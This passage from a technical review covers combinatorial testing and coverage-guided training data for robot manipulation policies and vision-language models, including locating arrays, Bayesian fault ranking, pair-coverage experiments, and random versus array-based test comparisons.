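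The tester then starts from the failed test and changes one factor at a time. The robot succeeds with normal light, so dim light is part of the cause. It also succeeds with the original camera position, so the shifted camera is part of the cause too. It still fails with the bowl moved, so the bowl's position doesn't matter. With three extra tests, the tester has identified the cause as dim light combined with a shifted camera. The nine-factor kitchen would need nine extra tests per failed row, provided that the replacement values don't cause failures of their own.

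With a larger array, testers sometimes need no extra tests to find the cause of a failure. In Grömping's example of a 56-test array for six factors, if only test 10 fails, ruling out every pair of settings that appears in a passing test leaves one possible cause. If only test 36 fails, three pairs remain, and the tester needs further tests or engineering judgement to choose between them.

### Locating and detecting arrays

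Some arrays include enough rows to identify the cause without follow-up tests. In a locating array, no two t-way combinations appear in exactly the same set of rows, so if one combination causes all the failures, the set of failed rows identifies it. The four-test array isn't a locating array, since its three suspected combinations all appear only in test 4. To identify d causes at once, a locating array must give every set of d combinations its own pattern of rows.

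A detecting array meets a stricter condition. For any set of d combinations and any combination outside that set, at least one row must contain the outside combination and none of the d. Every harmless combination then appears in at least one passing test, so the tester can attribute the failures to exactly those combinations that appear in a failed test and in no passing test.

*Constrained Detecting Arrays* (Jin, Shi and Tsuchiya, 2021) compares the three kinds of array for an online shop with three prices, two shipping addresses, three delivery speeds and four payment methods. Ignoring rules about which values may occur together, the covering array for pairs has 13 rows, the locating array 19 and the detecting array 24, out of 72 possible tests. The detecting array has five more rows than the locating array to protect against a wrong guess about the number of causes. If there are more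 than d causes, it may also flag harmless combinations, but it never rules out a real cause. Neither array is guaranteed to find a cause that involves more than t factors.

Building such arrays for several causes is hard. *Faster Location in Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Dougherty, Green and Kim, 2023) gives an example with 20 factors of three values each, which have 1,710 two-way combinations. To locate two causes, a program that checks every pair of sets of these combinations must make more than a trillion comparisons. The paper's method avoids many of them and can locate two causes in some systems, while earlier methods could generally locate only one.

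### Ranking the suspects

A tester who has only a covering array can rank the remaining suspects by probability. *BayesFLo* (Ji, Mak and colleagues, 2024) gives each single value a small prior probability of causing failure and multiplies these to get the prior for a combination, so combinations of many factors start with low probabilities, in line with the few-factor assumption. After the tests, every combination that appears in a passing test gets a probability of zero. The method then divides each remaining suspect's prior by the prior probability that the suspects could account for all the failed tests that contain it.

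Light, camera and bowl have six values in total, so a natural prior is 1/6 for each. A pair then starts at 1/36 and the triple at 1/216. The probability that at least one of the four suspects in test 4 causes failure is

1 − (35/36)³ × (215/216) = 8.5%.

Each pair ends up at 2.8 / 8.5, or 33%. If the laboratory has just installed new lamps and a new camera mount, the tester can double the prior for their values, which changes the ranking:

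| Suspect | Equal priors | Light and camera doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Dim light, shifted camera | 33% | 50% |
| Dim light, usual bowl position | 33% | 25% |
| Shifted camera, usual bowl position | 33% | 25% |
| All three | 5% | 8% |

The columns add up to more than 100% because more than one suspect may be a cause.

Ji and colleagues tried the method on tests of a car's emergency braking for pedestrians and cyclists. The tests varied 15 factors, and the planted cause of failure was a reflective road combined with high speed. Six of the 23 tests in their pairwise array failed, leaving 54 suspect pairs. With equal priors, the true cause tied for first place at 50%. It tied because, in their table of tests, a pair made up of one sky condition and rain appears in exactly the same six tests as the true cause. No analysis of those results could separate the two pairs, but a locating array would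 have separated them by design.

Doubling the priors of five newly added factors broke the tie and raised the probability of the true cause to 67%, but speed was one of the five, so the prior happened to favour the right answer. A single test with a reflective road, high speed and no rain would have been stronger evidence.

The method did better on a fault in an aircraft collision-avoidance program. The true cause involved three of 12 factors, and only two of 19 tests failed. Even with equal priors, the method ranked this cause first, with a probability of 55%. Two older methods, which examine all suspect pairs before any triples, would have had the tester check eight pairs first.

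### Random passes clear the real cause

Elimination and BayesFLo both assume that a combination that triggers failure does so every time. Suppose dim light with a shifted camera makes a robot fail in 90% of rollouts and appears in eight rows, each run once. There is a 57% chance that at least one of the eight succeeds, which would lead the tester to rule out the real cause. At a failure rate of 50%, the chance is 99.6%. Extra runs make this worse, because any one of them could succeed by luck.

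The tester can avoid this by treating each result as evidence instead of proof. Suppose the robot fails in 80% of runs that include the real cause and 5% of runs that don't. When a run includes a suspect, a failure multiplies the odds that the suspect is the cause by 0.80 / 0.05 = 16, and a success multiplies them by 0.20 / 0.95 = 0.21. After one of each, the odds are still 3.4 times as high as before. But the tester has to estimate the two failure rates, and a poor estimate can change how the suspects rank.

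Dougherty and colleagues deal with unreliable results by adding "separation" to a locating array, so that the row patterns of any two suspects differ in at least a set number of rows. If they differ in at least three, one wrong result still leaves the observed failures closest to the real cause's pattern. This works for occasional errors, but a cause that triggers a failure only half the time would produce about four wrong results in its eight rows. The tester would first have to repeat each row and estimate its failure rate.

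Changing one factor at a time also becomes slow. A tester needs about 20 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of telling a 50% failure rate from a 10% one. For nine factors, that means 20 runs of the failed row and 180 of the altered ones, instead of nine extra tests. The 200 runs take about 14 hours on a robot reset by hand. Dougherty and colleagues conclude that adaptive testing, which chooses each test from earlier results, doesn't suit nondeterministic systems. Their conclusion holds for methods that treat a single pass or failure as final, but an adaptive method can allow for noise.

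### One failure can hide another

Masking occurs when one cause of failure in a test hides whether another is present. In software, an early crash can stop the program before it reaches code that depends on other settings. Sabancı University's *Combinatorial Interaction Testing* explains that those settings don't count as tested until a tester runs them in another configuration or repeats the test after the crash is fixed.

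A robot that never picks up the mug likewise provides no information about whether it can put the mug on the tray. Suppose a policy misses the grasp in 80% of rollouts. If a pair that involves the destination appears in eight rows, each run once, there is a 17% chance that the robot reaches the placing stage in none of them. The array would still have 100% combination coverage. If testers recorded how far each rollout got, they could count a destination as tested only when the robot tried to place something there.

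*Feedback driven adaptive combinatorial testing* (Dumlu, Yılmaz and colleagues, 2011) proposed using the results of earlier tests to schedule new ones for combinations that masking may have left untested. For robots, the difficulty is finding a scene without the first cause. There may be no such scene if a policy fails nearly everywhere, as the four policies did on new LIBERO-Goal instructions.

Masking also misleads a tester who changes one factor at a time. Suppose a test fails with dim light and a shifted camera, and either alone is enough to cause failure. The robot still fails when the tester restores only one of them, so neither factor appears to matter until the tester restores both together.

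Rules about allowed combinations can make two causes impossible to separate. If "the left bowl" requires a second bowl on the table, and every scene with a second bowl in dim light fails, then every dim scene with that phrase fails too. Jin and colleagues define masking in this stricter sense and do not require their arrays to identify such cases.

Compensated successes, which Sawada and Kasahara counted in 55 of OpenVLA-OFT's 400 cases at medium severity, cause a different error. If the robot fails when only the camera is shifted but succeeds when its arm also starts in a different pose, elimination rules out the shifted camera as a cause. But in a kitchen where the arm always starts in its usual pose, the shifted camera is the problem the developer needs to fix.

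### Regression and adaptive tests

A regression can account for both chance and compensation. It estimates the probability of success using a term for each value and, if the tester wants, a term for each pair. One lucky success then shifts the estimates slightly but doesn't rule out any value or pair as a cause of failure, and a pair's term can raise the estimated probability of success as well as lower it.

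The nine kitchen factors need 457 terms (one baseline, 31 for single values and 425 for pairs), but a pairwise array has at most 64 tests, too few to estimate them all. The tester must run many more tests, leave out most pairs, or use a method that assumes most pair terms are close to zero.

*ROBOGATE* runs most of its extra tests where success is uncertain. The first stage ran 20,000 simulated attempts by a scripted controller, spread evenly over the tested conditions and split equally between two robot arms. The second stage added 10,000 attempts for one arm, in conditions where first-stage success rates were between 30% and 70%. The regression's AUC, the chance that the model rates a random failure as riskier than a random success, rose from 0.754 to 0.780. The second score comes from a different mix of tests, so the rise doesn't prove that the model improved.

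This search could also miss the failures that covering arrays target. It divides the range of each continuous parameter into ten bins and looks for bins with middling success rates, one parameter at a time. Suppose the robot fails only when two parameters each fall in one particular bin. Each of those bins still has a success rate of about 90%, so the second stage would skip them. The search also needs a mix of successes and failures, but all seven VLA models in the study failed all 68 industrial test scenarios.

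Liao and colleagues designed their adaptive method for real robots and tested it in 2,331 rollouts. After a few random tests, they fit a statistical model that predicts the robot's score in every untried condition and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. They then run the test expected to be most informative, update the model and repeat. One version of the model, a Gaussian process, includes a term for random variation in the scores. One of the selection rules they compared favours conditions where the uncertainty comes from a lack of data over conditions where the results are erratic.

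With a budget of 100 trials, the method typically saved 20 to 40 trials compared with random testing. It never repeats a condition, because results from nearby conditions serve as approximate repeats. This substitution makes sense for positions on a grid but not for unordered values such as target objects. The experiments covered only three factors and did not compare the method with a covering array.

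A tester could combine the two approaches by replacing the random starting tests with a pairwise array, so that every pair appears at least once, and then using the model to choose which rows to repeat or alter. Ji and colleagues suggest using BayesFLo's probabilities in a similar way, to choose new tests, but leave this to future work. For use on a robot, BayesFLo would first have to be changed so that it no longer assigns a probability of zero after a single success.

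## Choosing training data by combinations

Counting combinations can also help a developer choose training data. Most robot policies learn from demonstrations, which are recordings of a person or a program doing the task, and each demonstration contains one value of every factor. Covering every combination is as impractical in training as in testing, so the developer hopes the policy will handle many combinations that have no demonstrations. Covering every value is not enough, as Yang and colleagues found with new pairings of cube and plate. With three or more factors, a developer could cover every pair of values from different factors and omit most larger combinations.

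### Measuring what a data set contains

A developer can calculate the combination coverage of a data set D just as a tester does for a list of tests:

CCᵗ(D) = |Dᵗ| / |Uᵗ|

Here Dᵗ is the set of t-way combinations in the data, Uᵗ is the set of all allowed ones, and the bars denote the size of a set.

Many allowed combinations may never come up where the robot works. Set-difference coverage therefore compares the training data S with data T from deployment:

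SDCCᵗ(T, S) = |Tᵗ \ Sᵗ| / |Tᵗ|

The numerator counts the combinations that occur in T but not in S. A score of 0 means training included every combination found in deployment, and a score of 1 means it included none.

This example again uses light, camera and bowl, with 0 for normal and 1 for changed. The developer recorded demonstrations in three kinds of scene, and the robot then works in three kinds of scene in a customer's kitchen.

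| Scenes | Light and camera | Light and bowl | Camera and bowl | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training: 000, 001, 010 | 00, 01 | 00, 01 | 00, 01, 10 | 7 |
| Deployment: 000, 100, 011 | 00, 01, 10 | 00, 01, 10 | 00, 11 | 8 |

The training data contain 7 of the 12 possible pairs, a coverage of 58%. Three of the eight deployment pairs are missing from training, so the set-difference coverage is 3/8, or 37.5%. In the other direction, two of the seven training pairs never occur in deployment, so the set-difference coverage is 2/7, or 29%.

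Two of the three missing pairs involve dim light, which the policy was never trained on. The third, a shifted camera with a moved bowl, combines two familiar changes. The measure counts both kinds of pair equally, although one may be much harder for a policy than the other. It also ignores frequency, so a pair that occurs in the kitchen once a year counts as much as one that occurs every evening.

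### Early results on classifiers

Researchers first tried these measures on classifiers. In *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022) trained a small network on 9,000 upright handwritten digits and tested it on rotated ones. They described each image by four factors: the digit, whether it contains a closed loop, how much ink it has, and which of 25 regions it falls into when another network compresses it. At a rotation of 30 degrees, the classifier correctly identified 76% of images whose pairs of values had all appeared in training, but only 51% of images with at least one new pair. At 45 degrees, the figures were 49% and 18%.

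Images with new pairs were therefore harder to classify, but the overall score was a poor guide to accuracy. As rotation increased from 15 to 90 degrees, accuracy fell from 95% to 17%, while the share of test pairs missing from training stayed between 5% and 10%. The reverse measure, the share of training pairs missing from the test images, rose from 4% to 28%. Even on images with no new pairs, accuracy dropped to 21% at 90 degrees, because the four factors captured only part of what rotation changes. Training the classifier further on only the images with new pairs did not improve its accuracy.

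Cody and Freeman (2023) tested six small tables of data on subjects such as wine and rice in *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics*, and found that the link between coverage and errors depended heavily on the data set. In *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage*, Katragadda, Cody and colleagues (2023) used missing combinations to choose which examples people should label next. Their best version, which also used the classifier's uncertainty, came first in six trials, while a standard method came first in seven.

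### Sixteen instructions out of 64

*Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, July 2026) tested pair coverage directly on robot training data. A simulated arm had to pick up one of four objects, place it in one of four containers and press one of four buttons, which makes 64 possible instructions. A motion planner supplied the demonstrations. The researchers trained each policy on a subset of the instructions and measured its success on the rest. Every training set included every object, container and button, and the total number of demonstrations stayed the same regardless of the number of instructions.

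| Instructions in training | Error on trained instructions | Error on unseen instructions | Success on unseen instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0065 | 0.0342 | 0.8% |
| 8 | 0.0066 | 0.0155 | 23.9% |
| 16 | 0.0067 | 0.0076 | 82.3% |

The error is the training loss, measured on new demonstrations for the unseen instructions. All three policies fitted the instructions they were trained on about equally well, but they differed in how well they predicted the movements for the unseen ones.

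Wang and colleagues counted how many of the three pairs in each unseen instruction had appeared in training. If training included object 1 with container 2, and container 2 with button 3, but never object 1 with button 3, the instruction "object 1, container 2, button 3" has a count of two. Across 55 training sets, success generally rose with this count, even among sets of the same size. The effect was strongest for sets of up to 12 instructions.

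The researchers then picked 16 instructions that contain each of the 48 pairs exactly once, which makes them an orthogonal array. A policy trained on these 16 succeeded in 78.2% of rollouts on the other 48 instructions. Training on all 64 gave 78.6% overall, so leaving out three-quarters of the instructions barely lowered the success rate.

One way to build such a set is to number the values from 0 to 3 and choose the button o + c for object o and container c, subtracting 4 if the sum is above 3. In any such set, two parts of the instruction determine the third. A policy could fit the training data perfectly by working out the button from the object and container without reading the button's name. It would then press the wrong button for every unseen instruction. The high score shows that these policies mostly learned the simpler rule of reading the button's name, although the training data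 did not require it.

A training set may not need to contain every pair. Success levelled off at about 16 instructions when the researchers sampled the sets, and 16 randomly drawn instructions cover only about 33 of the 48 pairs. Coverage made a clearer difference when demonstrations were scarce. When the total number of demonstrations was small or medium, training on the 16-instruction set beat training on all 64, because the policy got four times as many demonstrations of each instruction. The gap narrowed as the total grew.

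These results all come from small policies that Wang and colleagues trained from scratch, except for the image encoder, which turns camera images into numbers. It was pretrained and did not change during training. The policies received each part of an instruction as a separate symbol, so they never had to interpret a sentence. In a simulated task with 27 instructions, the researchers also trained a policy on human demonstrations of nine instructions that covered every pair. It succeeded in 11.7% of rollouts on those nine and 13.0% on the other 18. The similar rates fit the theory, but they are weak evidence for it because the policy failed in nearly nine out of ten rollouts even on the instructions it was trained on.

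### A bound in three parts

Wang and colleagues also derived a limit on how much worse a policy can do on new instructions. Let p describe the training data and q the test data. An instruction l has several parts: lᵢ is one of them, such as the object, and l₋ᵢ is all the others. The robot's observation is z and its action is a. The loss, which measures the error in the policy's predicted actions, lies between 0 and some maximum M. If Δ is the average loss in testing minus the average loss in training, then

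|Δ| ≤ M × (A + B + C), where

- A = ‖q(lᵢ) − p(lᵢ)‖₁
- B = the average over lᵢ of ‖q(l₋ᵢ | lᵢ) − p(l₋ᵢ | lᵢ)‖₁
- C = the average over l of ‖q(z, a | l) − p(z, a | l)‖₁

The double bars denote the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. This sum is 0 if the sets are identical and 2 if they don't overlap. A is large if the test uses objects that were rare or absent in training. B is large if familiar objects come with different containers and buttons. C is large if the same instruction comes with different scenes or movements. The proof replaces these three parts of the training data with those of the test data, one at a time. Each replacement can change the average loss by at most M times the corresponding difference.

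The bound guarantees little here. Suppose all 64 instructions are equally likely in the test, and lᵢ is the object. A is zero for any training set that uses the four objects equally often. B is 1.875 for a set of four instructions that use each object, container and button once, 1.5 for the set of 16 that covers every pair, and zero for all 64. The gap can never exceed M because the loss lies between 0 and M, so a limit of 1.5M adds no information.

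B also doesn't depend on pair coverage. The 16 instructions in which the button always has the same number as the container cover only 36 of the 48 pairs, yet B is still 1.5. The bound is useful for sorting the possible causes of failure, but the argument for covering pairs depends on the experiments.

### Skills that the policy has but doesn't select

A policy may fail on a new instruction because it can't do one of the steps, or because it can do every step but picks the wrong ones. To tell these apart, Wang and colleagues started with a policy trained on four instructions, which paired object 0 with container 0 and button 0, and so on up to 3. It did well on those four but succeeded in only 0.4% of rollouts on the other 60. They then trained it briefly on one demonstration of each of the 64 instructions, and success on those 60 rose to 54.7%.

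The policy had now seen each of the 60 instructions once, so 54.7% doesn't measure success on unseen instructions. The relevant comparison is with a new policy trained from scratch on the same total number of demonstrations, which did much worse. One demonstration is very little for learning how to grasp an object, but it may be enough to show which known movement an instruction calls for. The result therefore suggests that the policy already had the skills but was choosing the wrong ones. Success on the original four instructions fell somewhat after the extra training.

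With a total of 16 or 32 extra demonstrations, a set that covered every pair gave better results on unseen instructions than randomly chosen sets did. However, if a policy had already trained on the 16 pair-covering instructions, one more demonstration of each of the 64 instructions could lower success, perhaps because the policy overfitted to those few recordings.

### When one part of the instruction changes another

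In the pick, place and press task, the right way to grasp an object doesn't depend on the button. Wang and colleagues designed a second task in which the parts do depend on each other. The robot has to place two objects, one after the other, in different containers. The instruction names both objects but only the second object's container, so the robot must put the first object in some other container.

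The right first placement therefore depends on the pair formed by the first object and the second container. The researchers trained policies on 12 of 36 instructions and varied how many of the 12 possible pairs the training set contained: 12, 9, 6 or 4. With more pairs, the policies succeeded more often on unseen instructions and put the first object in the reserved container less often. On trained instructions the trend was the opposite, probably because fewer pairs meant more practice with each. With only four pairs, the robot also missed more grasps, and the researchers suspect this was because the data linked each first object to a particular second object.

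A common shortcut is to have a separate module signal the current step to the policy, which then reads only the part of the instruction for that step. This removes the term B from the bound. In the pick, place and press task, such a policy did well on new instructions after training on only a few. But in the two-container task, it doesn't receive the second container's name while it is placing the first object, so no amount of training data can teach it to avoid that container.

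A developer who knows which parts depend on each other can cover those combinations first. Otherwise, the developer can cover every pair, which would have included the important pair here. Covering pairs would not be enough if the right action depended on three parts at once.

### Collecting demonstrations across scenes

Changing a table's height takes work, unlike changing an instruction. In their 2024 study of data collection, Gao and colleagues therefore measured effort by the number of factor changes, so altering three factors between two demonstrations counts as three. They compared several ways of moving through the possible scenes. The table shows how many scenes some of these methods need for five factors with four values each, and how many of the 160 pairs of factor values those scenes cover.

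| Strategy | How the scene changes | Scenes | Pairs covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| No variation | It stays the same | 1 | 10 (6%) |
| Diagonal | Every factor takes a new value each time | 4 | 40 (25%) |
| L | One factor at a time differs from a base scene | 16 | 70 (44%) |
| Stair | One factor changes at a time, and earlier changes stay | 16 | 70 (44%) |
| Complete | Every combination | 1,024 | 160 (100%) |

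They also tried drawing whole scenes at random and varying only one factor. In simulation, with two factors of ten values each, Stair, L and Diagonal nearly matched the success rate of complete coverage after 20 factor changes instead of 100. With five factors, only Stair clearly beat random scenes.

Gao and colleagues trained a real robot to put a fork in a container. They recorded ten demonstrations in each of 16 scenes and added a large existing robot data set. In two new kitchens, the policy trained with Stair succeeded in 31 of 40 attempts, the one trained with L in 24, and the one trained without variation in 1.

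Combination coverage cannot explain why Stair did better than L, because the two strategies cover the same number of pairs and the same number of combinations at every higher strength. In L, each factor keeps its base value in 13 of the 16 scenes, and no scene differs from the base in more than one factor. Stair spreads the values more evenly, and many of its scenes differ from the base in several factors.

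A pairwise covering array would also need only 16 scenes and would cover all 160 pairs, but Gao and colleagues didn't test one. It would require more rearranging than Stair. In the standard array for five factors of four values, any two scenes differ in four factors, so moving through all 16 takes 60 changes, compared with 15 for Stair. The extra changes may be worth making if recording demonstrations takes much longer than rearranging the table.

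Some pairs need that coverage more than others. After training with L, the real robot succeeded in 8 of 9 new combinations of fork type and table texture, but in only 2 of 9 combinations of fork position and table height. Position and height both change the movement needed to grasp the fork, while a policy can mostly ignore the texture. The robot also succeeded much less often when a frozen image encoder replaced the trainable one. Two frozen encoders gave 2 and 0 successes in 27 attempts, compared with 15 for the policy that trained its own encoder and also used the existing data set. Wang and colleagues got good results with a different frozen encoder, but only in simulation and with new instructions, so their result may not carry over to new scenes on a real robot.

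### Follow-ups on pretrained policies

Most of these results come from policies much smaller than today's VLA models. Later studies have fine-tuned pretrained models, but they are mostly about which factors to vary, and none of them uses a covering array to choose training data.

Zha, Badithela and colleagues (2025), in *Guiding Data Collection via Factored Scaling Curves*, estimate how much a policy would gain from more demonstrations of each factor. They train the policy several times with different amounts of the existing data, fit a curve to the success rates for each factor, and collect the remaining demonstrations for the factors with the steepest curves. In one test, they fine-tuned π0 to put a computer mouse in a drawer. The policy succeeded in 66.7% of trials when all 100 new demonstrations varied the lighting or the table texture, and in 33.3% when the demonstrations were spread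 over all the factors in proportion to the predicted gains. With about 15 trials per policy, only differences about this large are informative. Each demonstration varied only one factor, so the method chooses individual factors rather than combinations.

Qi, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Up Strategically*, studied combinations within the instruction. They trained six policies on data in which two properties always went together, such as blue with star and red with cup. Then they asked for a blue cup in a scene that had only a blue star and a red cup. When a policy went for one of the two, it chose the blue star 59% to 79% of the time, depending on the model. Colour also dominated in most of the other comparisons, while policies often neglected size and the verb.

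The researchers used this ranking to choose training instructions. Their strategy, V, takes a staircase of combinations and adds others that vary a neglected factor. On a real robot, they fine-tuned GR00T N1.7 for three tasks with 16 instructions each, using 100 demonstrations per task. V succeeded in 54% to 67% of rollouts, random instructions in 38% to 50%, and L in 23% to 38%. In the task where they also tried all 16 instructions, V did better than the full set with 100 demonstrations, as the pair-covering set of Wang and colleagues had done on a small budget. In simulation, however, random selection beat V by 68% to 51% when the instructions varied the verb and the size.

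When Liao and colleagues fine-tuned a policy on demonstrations from the conditions where it was weakest, its performance improved in those conditions, but it didn't improve in most others and got worse in a few. A developer who adds demonstrations to fill a gap in coverage should therefore retest the combinations that already worked.

Another option is to change the training method instead of the demonstrations. Yang and colleagues keep the camera image from one demonstration and replace its instruction with a combination that nobody demonstrated. No recording shows the right movement for that image and instruction, so the method takes one from another demonstration that contains the required step, such as "place on the green plate". It trains the part of the model that represents the current step, while a separate part represents the scene. With this method, π0.5 improved on new pairings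 of cube and plate without new demonstrations.

### High coverage with low success, and the reverse

A high coverage score doesn't ensure that a policy learns to use the instruction. In *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding*, the policies had to grasp one of five objects. The hardest version placed the objects anywhere on the table and used up to 100,000 demonstrations, so every object must have appeared in every part of the table many times. SmolVLA still succeeded in 2% of rollouts and π0.5 in 6%. Increasing the number of demonstrations from 10,000 to 100,000 made no meaningful difference for SmolVLA.

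A policy can also succeed after training with very low coverage. In *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024), policies trained in 32 places, each with its own object, succeeded about 90% of the time in new places with new objects. Their training covered 32 of the 1,024 possible pairings, or 3%. However, each policy did only one task, such as folding a towel, so it never had to use an instruction to choose between objects. A policy can fold a towel without learning which room it was in, but to follow instructions it has to learn which object a word such as "cup" refers to.

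Large robot data sets often make that second link hard to learn. According to *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (2025), they consist of separate collections with little variety within each and little overlap between them. If one laboratory always records cups on a white table and another always records bowls on a wooden one, the policy can use the table to predict the object. Set-difference coverage would reveal the missing pairs if each demonstration were labeled with its table and object.

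### Why learning from pairs doesn't mean failing from pairs

The 78.2% result of Wang and colleagues does not support pairwise testing. A policy that can learn from pairs does not necessarily fail only on pairs, and in an ideal case all its failures would involve combinations of three or more factors.

If a policy always succeeds on the 16 trained instructions and always fails on exactly ten of the other 48, its success rate on unseen instructions is 79%, about the same as in the experiment. Each of the three pairs of values in a failing instruction also appears in one of the 16 instructions that succeed. No single value or pair can therefore be the cause, and all ten failures need at least three values. Pairwise tests can miss these failures, and training on every pair has already removed the ones such tests are good at finding.

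The real policies also failed on some trained instructions, and some of their failures were probably missed grasps that had little to do with the instruction. Separating these causes would require running each instruction repeatedly and recording which step went wrong. The training sets differed only in their instructions, so the experiment provides no evidence about failures that depend on lighting or camera position.

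A developer who plans training data this way needs a different array for testing. The 16 trained instructions are a pairwise covering array, so testing on them would give 100% pair coverage without trying any new instructions. The 64 instructions divide into four sets of 16 that each cover every pair, with the button given by o + c, o + c + 1, o + c + 2 or o + c + 3, subtracting 4 where necessary. Training on the first set and testing on the second tests every pair in an instruction that was not in the training data. The other 32 instructions remain untested, and the policy could still fail on one of them because of its particular combination of three values.

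## Covering suites compared with random tests and full enumeration

The obvious alternative to a covering array is an equally long list of random tests. Random lists need no special software and include most pairs of values by chance, so an array is worth building only if it finds failures that random tests would miss. Running every combination would show which failures each list misses, but this is rarely practical.

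### What random tests cover by chance

By the argument behind the earlier upper bounds, N random tests cover on average this share of the t-way combinations of factors with v values each:

1 − (1 − 1/vᵗ)ᴺ

For factors with four values, the formula gives these shares:

| Random tests | Pairs | Triples | Four-way combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 86% | 38% | 11% |
| 64 | 98% | 64% | 22% |
| 125 | over 99.9% | 86% | 39% |
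| 712 | nearly 100% | over 99.9% | 94% |

The number of factors doesn't appear in the formula, so the shares are the same for five factors as for fifty.

If a combination always causes failure, the formula also gives the chance that random tests expose it. For 20 factors with four values each, the 28-test array exposes every failure caused by a combination of two values. With 28 random tests, the chance of exposing any given one is 84%, and reaching 95% takes 47 tests. If the policy has ten separate failures of this kind, 28 random tests expose all ten only about 17% of the time.

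The array's advantage over random tests is smaller for failures that depend on more factors than the array's strength. Three factors with four values each have 64 combinations, and 28 tests can include at most 28 of them, or 44%. 28 random tests include 36% on average.

If the tester assigns the real values to the array's symbols at random, each row taken alone is a random test, with the same chance of failing. The array therefore doesn't produce more failures on average, and both 28-test lists include a given pair an average of 28/16 = 1.75 times. The array always includes the pair at least once, while the random list may include it four times or not at all.

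This benefit is small if the policy itself behaves randomly, and repeating tests can then matter more than choosing them well. If a pair of values causes failure in half of the rollouts that contain it, the array exposes the pair at most 70% of the time on average, compared with 59% for random tests. If the pair causes failure in one rollout out of ten, the figures are 17% and 16%.

The array helps most when a combination is rare. Some testers sample conditions at the rates they occur in real use. If dim light and a raised arm each occur in 5% of uses, independently of each other, there is only a 7% chance that at least one of 30 such tests includes both.

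Factors with many values have a similar effect. For example, Darwish and colleagues' pairwise list needed a separate instruction for each of 90 combinations. Drawing 90 instructions at random from the full 234 would cover only about 62 of those combinations.

### Arcuri and Briand's case for random tests

In *Formal Analysis of the Probability of Interaction Fault Detection Using Random Testing*, Arcuri and Briand (2012) proved that random testing of software with optional features becomes more effective as the number of features grows, and approaches the effectiveness of combinatorial testing. They assumed that no rules restrict which features may occur together.

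The earlier formula for on/off factors shows why. As factors are added, the shortest pairwise array gets slightly longer, so a random list of the same length is more likely to include any given pair.

| On/off factors | Tests in the shortest pairwise array | Chance that as many random tests include a given pair |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 68% |
| 10 | 6 | 82% |
| 126 | 10 | 94% |
| 1,716 | 14 | 98% |

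Arcuri and Briand concluded that random testing may do better on large systems, because building an array for hundreds or thousands of features takes a lot of computation. The robot factor models described so far have about 10 to 20 factors, too few for the two methods to converge.

Their argument about limited budgets is more relevant to robots. A tester who runs out of time halfway through an array loses its guarantee, whereas random tests still have a known minimum chance of finding a failure at any strength. But half an array can still cover more than the same number of random tests. In the 16-test array for five factors of four values, each pair of values from two factors appears exactly once. If the tester shuffles the rows and stops after eight, the chance that a given pair has been tested is 50%, compared with 40% for eight random tests.

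Rules about allowed combinations reverse the result. Arcuri and Briand showed that random testing can then be arbitrarily worse than combinatorial testing. Suppose ten small objects can each be on the table or not, and a large tray fits only when all ten are absent. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 allowed scenes without the tray and one with it. A hundred random scenes have a 9% chance of including the tray, while a pairwise array covers every allowed pair in six tests. With 20 small objects, the tray would appear in about one in a million scenes. A tester who notices the problem can choose whether to include the tray before choosing the other objects, but such cases are hard to spot in a model with dozens of rules.

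Wu, Nie and colleagues (2019) warn in *A Survey of Constrained Combinatorial Testing* that combinatorial testing can lose much of its ability to reveal failures if it handles constraints badly.

Böhme and Paul (2015), in *A Probabilistic Analysis of the Efficiency of Automated Software Testing*, assume that a random test takes one unit of time and a systematic test takes c units. They show that above some value of c, random testing finds more errors on average in a fixed time and reaches a given level of confidence sooner.

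For robots, c should be close to 1. The rollout takes far longer than choosing the test, and the 28-test array for 20 factors needs no search. Rearranging the scene also takes about as long for both kinds of test, because any two rows of the 16-test array differ in four of the five factors, and two random tests differ in 3.75 on average. A 95% chance of including a given pair requires 47 random tests, so random testing would be faster than the 28-test array only if each random test took less than 28/47, or about 60%, as long as an array test.

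### A full library of image and question changes

These calculations assume that failures have clearly defined triggers. Comparing the lists on a learned model requires running every combination and then checking which failures each shorter list would have found. Wan and Wang (2026) did this in *M³-Test* for visual question answering, where a model is given an image and a question about it and answers in words.

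One study took 1,500 questions about images and changed the images in five ways (blur, noise, compression, brightness and contrast) and the questions in five ways (typos, neighbouring-key errors, misread characters like those in scanned text, spacing and punctuation, and capital letters). Each change was applied at four strengths, giving 20 altered images and 20 altered versions of each question. Each question therefore had 441 tests, made up of the original, 40 single changes and 400 combinations of an altered image with an altered question. Four models with between 2.7 and 8 billion parameters gave 2.6 million answers in total.

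In one case, Qwen2.5-VL correctly answered "Black" when the image was slightly blurred, and also when the question had a few confused characters. With both changes, it answered "Brown". The model had passed all 40 single-change tests for this question and all 25 joint tests with both changes at full strength.

Qwen2.5-VL failed at least one joint test on 28.7% of the questions for which it had passed the original and all 40 single changes, though it failed only 0.5% of the joint tests. For Qwen3-VL, the figures were 25.8% and 0.4%. Among the questions for which the models also passed the 25 full-strength tests, Qwen2.5-VL failed another test in the library on 14% and Qwen3-VL on 11%. After the models passed 100 tests with equal strengths for image and question, the rates were 8% and 7%.

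Wan and Wang then gave each method 25 joint tests per question and counted how many of the vulnerable questions it found. The four factors in the pairwise arrays were the kind and strength of the image change and the kind and strength of the question change. There are five kinds of image change and five kinds of question change, so a pairwise array needs at least 25 tests. The array results are averages over 64 arrays.

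| Model | Random | Pairwise array | Strongest changes first | Combinations that broke other models first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 46% | 51% | 61% | 66% |
| LLaVA | 40% | 55% | 68% | 79% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 43% | 53% | 65% | 80% |
| Qwen3-VL | 44% | 57% | 68% | 80% |

The arrays beat random tests by 6 to 15 percentage points, but testing the strongest changes first did better than the best of the 64 arrays on every model.

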